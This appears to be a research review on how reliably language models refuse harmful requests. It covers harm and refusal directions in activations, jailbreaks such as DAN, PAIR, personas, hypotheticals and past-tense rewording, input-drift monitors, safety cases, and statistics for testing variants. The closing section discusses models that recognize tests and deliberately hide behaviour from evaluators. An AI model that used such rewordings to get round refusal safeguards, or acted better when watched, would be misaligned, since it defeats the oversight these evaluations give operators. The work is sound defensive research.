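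Two models can have the same refusal rate and still respond quite differently to rewordings of the prompts they refuse. But a rewording could qualify with a cosine similarity of only 0.60 to the original, so some pairs may have been far apart. The inconsistency score also rises when the token embeddings of the refused and accepted prompts differ more. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model refused one prompt and accepted a nearly identical one.

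### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that activations along the refusal direction do not always show whether a model has detected harm. They compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, including the chat template's closing markers. Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to answer it, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model refused.

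In the cinema example, the activations at the end of "How did the film end?" might resemble those for other requests for spoilers, but a few tokens later they might resemble those for questions about parking.

To check that harm and refusal have separate directions, Zhao and colleagues followed harmless requests with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

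When the researchers posted about the work on the LessWrong forum, a reader objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a real refusal. The researchers replied that the direction seems to trigger the words models use when they refuse. It is an open question whether models also represent the more general idea of declining to answer.

The harm signal can be useful even when refusal fails. On Qwen2, a detector based on it correctly classified 75% of persuasive jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

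In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of attack. The table shows the measurements for successful attacks, taken just before the model began its answer.

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR (fluent rewriting) | Suppressed | Present |
| Requests disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

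DAN matches the pattern that Zhao and colleagues describe, in which a model detects harm and answers anyway. PAIR is harder to explain, because the refusal signal was present and the model still gave a harmful answer. Chua and colleagues list suppression of the refusal direction as a general feature of successful attacks, but their results for PAIR contradict this. A boundary along one refusal direction therefore doesn't fully explain when models refuse.

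For DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong during the first 32 tokens of the harmful answer, too late to stop it. Chua and colleagues therefore trained models to activate both signals together. For a harmful prompt, their penalty is

max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

where a and b are the strengths of the harm and refusal signals and m is the level that each should reach. A similar penalty applies while the model writes its answer. The training reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen2.5 7B, without increasing wrong refusals. It also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for some of the improvement.

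Models may also represent harmfulness and refusal separately in longer conversations. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) found that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as attacks progressed, but the harm direction stayed only weakly aligned with a direction related to refusal. They derived the refusal-related direction by comparing successful and failed attacks, so it may reflect more than refusal.

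Turning a statement into a question can stop a model from refusing it, even when an added answer restores the original meaning. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared statements, the same statements as questions, and the questions followed by agreement. For a film, these might be "The hero dies at the end", "Does the hero die at the end?" and "Does the hero die at the end? Yes, he does." In 13 cases, Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused the statement but neither of the other versions, even though the version with agreement always endorsed the original statement.

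The researchers then gave the model the statement but replaced some of its activations with those from the question. Replacing them at 22 tokens in one late layer removed the refusal in all seven cases tested. This suggests that the form of the request changed the internal processing that leads the model to refuse. The 13 cases come from one model, and the researchers picked them because they showed the pattern, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

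### Closeness to refusal triggers

Distance can still be informative when it is measured in the model's own activations, against what the model learned to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* took harmful requests from refusal training data, removed only the harmful part, and called the harmless remainder a refusal trigger. If "Tell me how the film ends" were a harmful request, its trigger might be "Tell me about the film".

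In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 on the original harmful requests and some ordinary harmless ones. Its refusal rate on the triggers rose from 3.6% to 71.4%. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the triggers to be less and less like the originals.

| Harmless request | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|
| Original trigger | 71.4% |
| Light paraphrase | 70.6% |
| Some details removed | 64.3% |
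| Much more general request | 45.4% |

The light paraphrase made almost no difference, while a large rewrite removed more than a third of the refusals. An operator would hope for this pattern, where small changes have small effects. It doesn't conflict with the past-tense results, because the paraphrase in the published example is still a present-tense instruction, which refusal training covers well.

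The researchers also compared activations for ordinary harmless prompts in a fine-tuned Llama 2. The prompts the model wrongly refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the prompts it answered.

However, they measured this closeness at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. The fine-tuned Llama 2 refused about 95% of the triggers, so a wrongly refused prompt may look close to the triggers partly because the model is about to refuse both. The distance would then reflect the model's decision to refuse more than the cause of that decision. It could still be useful for monitoring, and this may help explain why detectors based on refusal-related activations caught some attacks so well.

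The comparison covered only harmless prompts. To apply the finding to past-tense requests, researchers would have to test whether models are more likely to answer harmful requests that are far from every trigger.

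## What a distance measure can support in a safety assessment

If an input monitor shows that requests have moved far from those in the safety assessment, the operator can treat this as an alarm and test the model again. If they have hardly moved, the operator may treat this as an all-clear and continue to rely on the old results.

Distance alone can justify an alarm, because an operator has good reason to retest when the tested requests no longer resemble the traffic, whether or not refusal has broken. But a weekly check with a 5% false alarm rate leads to two or three needless retests a year, and harmless changes in traffic will add more. That is acceptable if a retest means rerunning a few hundred stored requests, but probably not if it means weeks of work by experts.

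A small distance shows only that requests are similar by one embedding model's measure. To conclude that the AI being assessed still refuses, the operator also needs evidence that no small change of wording breaks refusal, or at least that very few do. The Wasserstein bound would provide this evidence if anyone knew how abruptly refusal can change, but nobody does. The operator therefore has to test actual rewordings.

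### What guidance and safety cases ask for

In official guidance, input monitoring is mostly a way to raise alarms. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies, tells operators to monitor both inputs and outputs and to compare data distributions for signs of drift. For high-stakes uses such as healthcare, it recommends monitoring performance continuously, supplemented by input analysis.

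It also offers the rule of thumb that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This is a weak guide for refusal. If the cinema's software starts adding a persona to every prompt on Monday, the change is abrupt but nobody is attacking. An attacker who sends a few past-tense questions barely changes the traffic.

Developers of general-purpose AI models who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to monitoring their models after release, partly to learn whether a risk they had accepted has become unacceptable. The code lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, bug bounties and logging of inputs and outputs, but none is a limit on input distance.

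Signatories must also report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. A developer that relies on refusals could list "a common rewording gets harmful answers" as one. "The average input has moved by 0.3" would be easier to check, but refusals could still work after such a shift or fail without one.

Draft guidance on medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also focuses on performance. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the agency warns that data drift can affect a device in ways its users may not notice. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the agency's advice that manufacturers should have a plan to "identify and respond to changes in performance". Monitoring only the inputs would not meet that expectation.

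No one has yet settled how far inputs must move before an operator acts. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked for performance baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and their report lists both as gaps. A threshold is also useful only if someone responds when it is crossed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, so its value depends on timely action, such as human review or a return to an earlier version of the system.

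A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team, people paid to get around the safeguards, tries to make the assistant answer them. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered in a given time and uses the results to estimate how far the safeguards deter misuse.

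The red team keeps working after release, and the developer must fix the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes a threshold. Confidence that the assessment still holds therefore comes from new attempts to break the safeguards, not from input distance. If changing a request's tense were enough to break them, a red team would probably find out within minutes.

The argument also allows for sudden failure. The developer must put an upper limit on the risk that would arise over the next month if the safeguards stopped working. The month stands in for the time needed to notice the problem and respond. An operator with an input monitor could likewise ask how long a sudden break in refusal would go unnoticed if the distance stayed small.

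A single event can reopen a safety case. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute, someone posts a jailbreak on social media, and the response team revisits the safety case to decide whether the existing safeguards are sufficient. The average input may not have changed at all by then.

### A test for the monitor

An operator who wants to use a small distance as an all-clear can test whether the monitor deserves that trust:

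1. Choose harmful requests that the model refuses in plain wording. Send each one several times, because a request that sometimes gets an answer without any rewording would distort the results.
2. Write variants of each request for every kind of change: past tense, technical terms, different tones, personas, several questions in one prompt. Have a person check that each variant still asks for the same thing. "How did the film end?" passes this check, but "How do people usually spoil films?" does not.
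3. Make the same changes to harmless requests on the same topics. "Tell me when the film ends" becomes "When did the film end?"
4. Set the alarm level from ordinary traffic before looking at any results. DriftGuard's developers set their levels by hand, which made it hard to interpret the lack of an alarm.
5. Send every variant through the complete system, with its usual system prompt and settings. Record the monitor's distance and the model's answer, and have a judge compare the answer with the original request.
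6. Count the harmful answers to variants below the alarm level, and the harmless variants above it.

Suppose an operator tests 300 harmful and 300 harmless variants and gets these made-up results:

| Variant | Below the alarm level | Above the alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 228 | 22 |
| Harmful, answered | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless | 285 | 15 |

This monitor has some value, since it flags 20% of the variants that broke refusal and only 9% of those that didn't. But 40 of the 268 harmful variants below the alarm level, about 15%, got a harmful answer, so a small distance would be poor grounds for treating a prompt as safe. The monitor also flags 5% of the harmless variants, and because nearly all real traffic is harmless, most of its alarms would be false.

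A monitor that compares batches also needs to be tested on mixed traffic, because unchanged messages dilute a rare change. The operator can add the reworded requests to stored traffic at rates such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and find the lowest rate that sets off the alarm.

### Twenty-five variants of each refused request

No published study appears to have run all these steps on refusals. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026), a small exploratory study, covers the part that concerns the model's answers but did not measure distances. Heverin collected 66 harmful requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, then wrote 25 variants of each.

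The variants came from five families. For the film question, they might look like this:

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Giving the model a role | "You are a film critic. Tell me how the film ends." |
| Changing the amount of detail | "Tell me in one sentence how the film ends." |
| Adding a limit | "Tell me how the film ends, but leave out the details." |
| Making it hypothetical | "If someone asked how the film ends, what would you say?" |
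| Making it more abstract | "What kind of ending does the film have?" |

Heverin read the answers and sorted them into refusals, partial answers and full answers. A partial answer declined the request but still included something useful. Both partial and full answers count as failures.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to variants | 1,649 | 1,625 |
| Refused | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Partly answered | 1.7% | 1.0% |
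| Fully answered | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Requests with at least one failure | 31.8% | 27.7% |

Assessors who tried one wording per request would probably find that GPT-4.1 refuses about 95% of the time. That would be accurate as an average, but the model did not refuse nearly a third of the requests in at least one of 25 wordings.

The failures also cluster. If every variant had the same independent 5.3% chance of failing, the share of requests with at least one failure would be

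1 − 0.947²⁵ ≈ 74%

The actual share was less than half of that. GPT-4.1 failed on 87 variants, which came from 21 of the 66 requests, or about four each. If GPT-4o's failures were independent, the share would be 67%, but it was 27.7%. Some requests seem to be close to the point where the model stops refusing, while most seem far from it.

Heverin found that the type of content requested predicted failure better than the family of rewording did. GPT-4.1 failed on 24.0% of variants that asked for a ransomware note, 9.3% of those for a program that records keystrokes, and none of those for malware code. GPT-4o's rates had the same order. The family of rewording was only weakly associated with the outcome, at 0.09 for GPT-4.1 and 0.08 for GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1.

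The result for ransom notes may come from a single request and its 25 variants. The two models' failure rates, 24.0% and 16.0%, are exactly 6 and 4 failures out of 25. The same percentages could also come from a larger group, and the text doesn't give the size of each group.

Some of the failures may be acceptable answers. Heverin describes the variants as keeping the meaning, but several families ask for less detail or a more general description. If the cinema's assistant answers "What kind of ending does the film have?" with "a sad one", it has arguably done nothing wrong. Heverin also reports no control in which the original wording was sent 25 times, so some failures could be due to chance. Both problems would make rewording look more harmful than it is. Neither model is current, so the exact rates matter less than the clustering.

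Heverin summarizes the variety of outcomes with an entropy, which in this case is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each of the three groups. H is zero if all 25 answers fall into the same group. The median request had an entropy of zero on both models, which fits the finding that most requests never failed. But a request that got a full answer all 25 times would also score zero, so the entropy has to be read alongside the refusal rate.

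### How many requests to test

Failures cluster in certain requests, which changes what an operator should sample. The GPT-4.1 results roughly fit a simple model in which a third of the requests are fragile and fail on one variant in six, and the rest never fail. Under this model, testing k variants of a fragile request has a 1 − (5/6)ᵏ chance of finding at least one failure.

| Variants per request | Chance of catching a fragile request |
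|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 25 | 99% |

To find out which requests are fragile, an operator needs many variants of each. To estimate the overall failure rate, more requests help more than more variants, because variants of one request largely repeat the same information. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average:

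design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of variants per request and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same request. In the simple model ρ is about 0.12, so with 25 variants the design effect is almost 4. GPT-4.1's 1,649 answers therefore estimate the failure rate only as precisely as a little over 400 independent answers would.

The same caution applies when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%. No failures in 300 independent requests therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

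The limit depends on what those 300 tests were. If they were 12 requests with 25 variants each, there are only 12 independent requests, and up to 22% of requests could fail on at least one of 25 variants, since the chance of seeing no failures in 12 requests at that rate is also about 5% (0.78¹²). If the tests covered five kinds of change with 60 requests each, the limit for each kind is about 5%. An all-clear applies only to variants below the alarm level, so if only 100 of the 300 were below it, the limit for those is about 3%.

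The limit also applies only to the kinds of change tested and to requests like the ones sampled. If the cinema found no failures in 300 past-tense requests, it would still have no evidence about visitors who write in slang.

### Replaying the test pairs

After the test, the operator has a set of refused requests, each paired with its variants. Replaying them on a schedule, and after every change to the model or its instructions, can reveal a change in the model itself, which no input-distance measure can detect.

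In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, and by 31 points on Qwen3.5 9B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and calls them exploratory.

An operator who replays the pairs and finds fewer refusals has to decide whether the model changed or the difference is noise. Kaplan's method addresses this by checking the test itself before anyone relies on it.

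The first check is a null test. Kaplan compared two independent samples of answers from the same model, which should differ only by chance. Across 40 versions and settings of the models, the confidence interval for the difference in refusals of harmful requests included zero every time. The second check is whether the test detects a change of known size. For this, Kaplan replaced a growing share of the correct medical answers in the training data with harmful ones.

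The method also reports the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

With 35 harmful requests, the smallest change in refusal rate that the test could reliably detect was about 11 to 23 percentage points, so a drop from 95% to 88% could easily go unnoticed. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, reducing a minimum detectable change of 14.7 points to 5 would take about 35 × (14.7/5)², or 300 requests. The other minimums in Kaplan's results give estimates from about 170 to 760 requests.

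When the test finds no change, Kaplan also states how large a change it could have missed. It would be better for the cinema to do the same and report that any change in refusals was probably smaller than 5 points on the tested requests, rather than report "no change in refusals".

Kaplan treats each question as the independent unit, because answers to paraphrases of one question resemble each other. In these experiments, that resemblance multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, close to the estimate from Heverin's data. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness. The judge contributed 2% to 16% of it in the comparisons Kaplan analyzed, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

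Kaplan's method compares versions of a model, but an operator could adapt it to compare wordings. As a null test, the operator would send the original requests to the same model twice. The operator would then compare each request's original wording with its past-tense version. For a known dose, the operator would replace 5%, 10% and 20% of the requests with variants already known to break refusal, and check that the measured rate rises by about the right amount.

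The replay has to use the same settings as the live system. In tests of whether models sought extra resources or influence for themselves, a version of Qwen trained on three-quarters harmful data scored within 3 points of a version trained only on correct answers when reasoning was on. With reasoning off, its score was 30 points lower. An operator who shortens or disables reasoning to save money therefore can't rely on tests run with it on. Readings also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so a small drop after a change of server may mean nothing.

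### Checking the answers for harm

Replayed pairs contain only wordings that someone thought of in advance. A judge that reads the system's real answers can catch a harmful answer whatever wording produced it. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a classifier reviews each input and output together, blocks harmful answers and logs each incident.

The difficulty is that harmful answers are rare. Take the earlier example of ten million messages with 10,000 harmful requests, where a switch to the past tense raises the number of harmful answers from 100 to 5,700. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The results would be:

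| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 90 | 5,130 |
| Other answers flagged | about 100,000 | about 99,900 |
| Share of flagged answers that are harmful | 0.1% | 4.9% |

The number of flags rises by 5%, far more than chance would explain. But the same rise would occur if the judge's false alarm rate went from 1% to 1.05%, perhaps because a new film led visitors to ask about violent scenes. The staff could check whether harmful answers caused the rise by reading a random sample of flagged answers. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about 10 harmful answers after the switch and probably none before it.

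Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel in a comparison as long as they are the same before and after a change. The argument works well for replayed pairs, because the questions stay fixed. It is weaker for live traffic, where the questions also change and may lead to different errors. Consistency also doesn't help with harm that the judge always misses. If the judge doesn't classify "the hero's funeral was lovely" as a spoiler, it will miss that answer every time.

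### Untested changes and recognized tests

The most serious objection to an all-clear, however many test pairs support it, is that it may not cover kinds of change nobody has thought to test. Before 2024, a careful operator could have tested odd characters, translations and role play without thinking of the past tense. Operators can reduce this risk by turning unfamiliar wordings from real traffic into new test pairs. Distance measures can help find these wordings, though they may miss ordinary-looking ones such as past-tense questions. Rewriting inputs in neutral language reduces the variety that reaches the model, but the rewriting step needs its own tests.

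Test pairs can also become less useful if a model is trained on them, because it may then pass those pairs and still fail on a slightly different wording. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data and updates the models every 24 hours. This is sensible, but an operator should also keep some test pairs out of training.

A model may recognize a test and behave better than it does with real users. Clymer and colleagues list as a premise that the model's behavior in the evaluation represents its behavior in use. Kaplan had two judge models rate how much each question looked like a test. The average was 6 out of 7, and harmful requests scored highest. Among the 30 questions about self-interest, answers to the more test-like ones changed no less than answers to the others, so recognition probably didn't distort those results. This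 is weak evidence about a model that hides its behavior on purpose. Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use, or reading the model's internal activations, but did not test either method against deliberate hiding.
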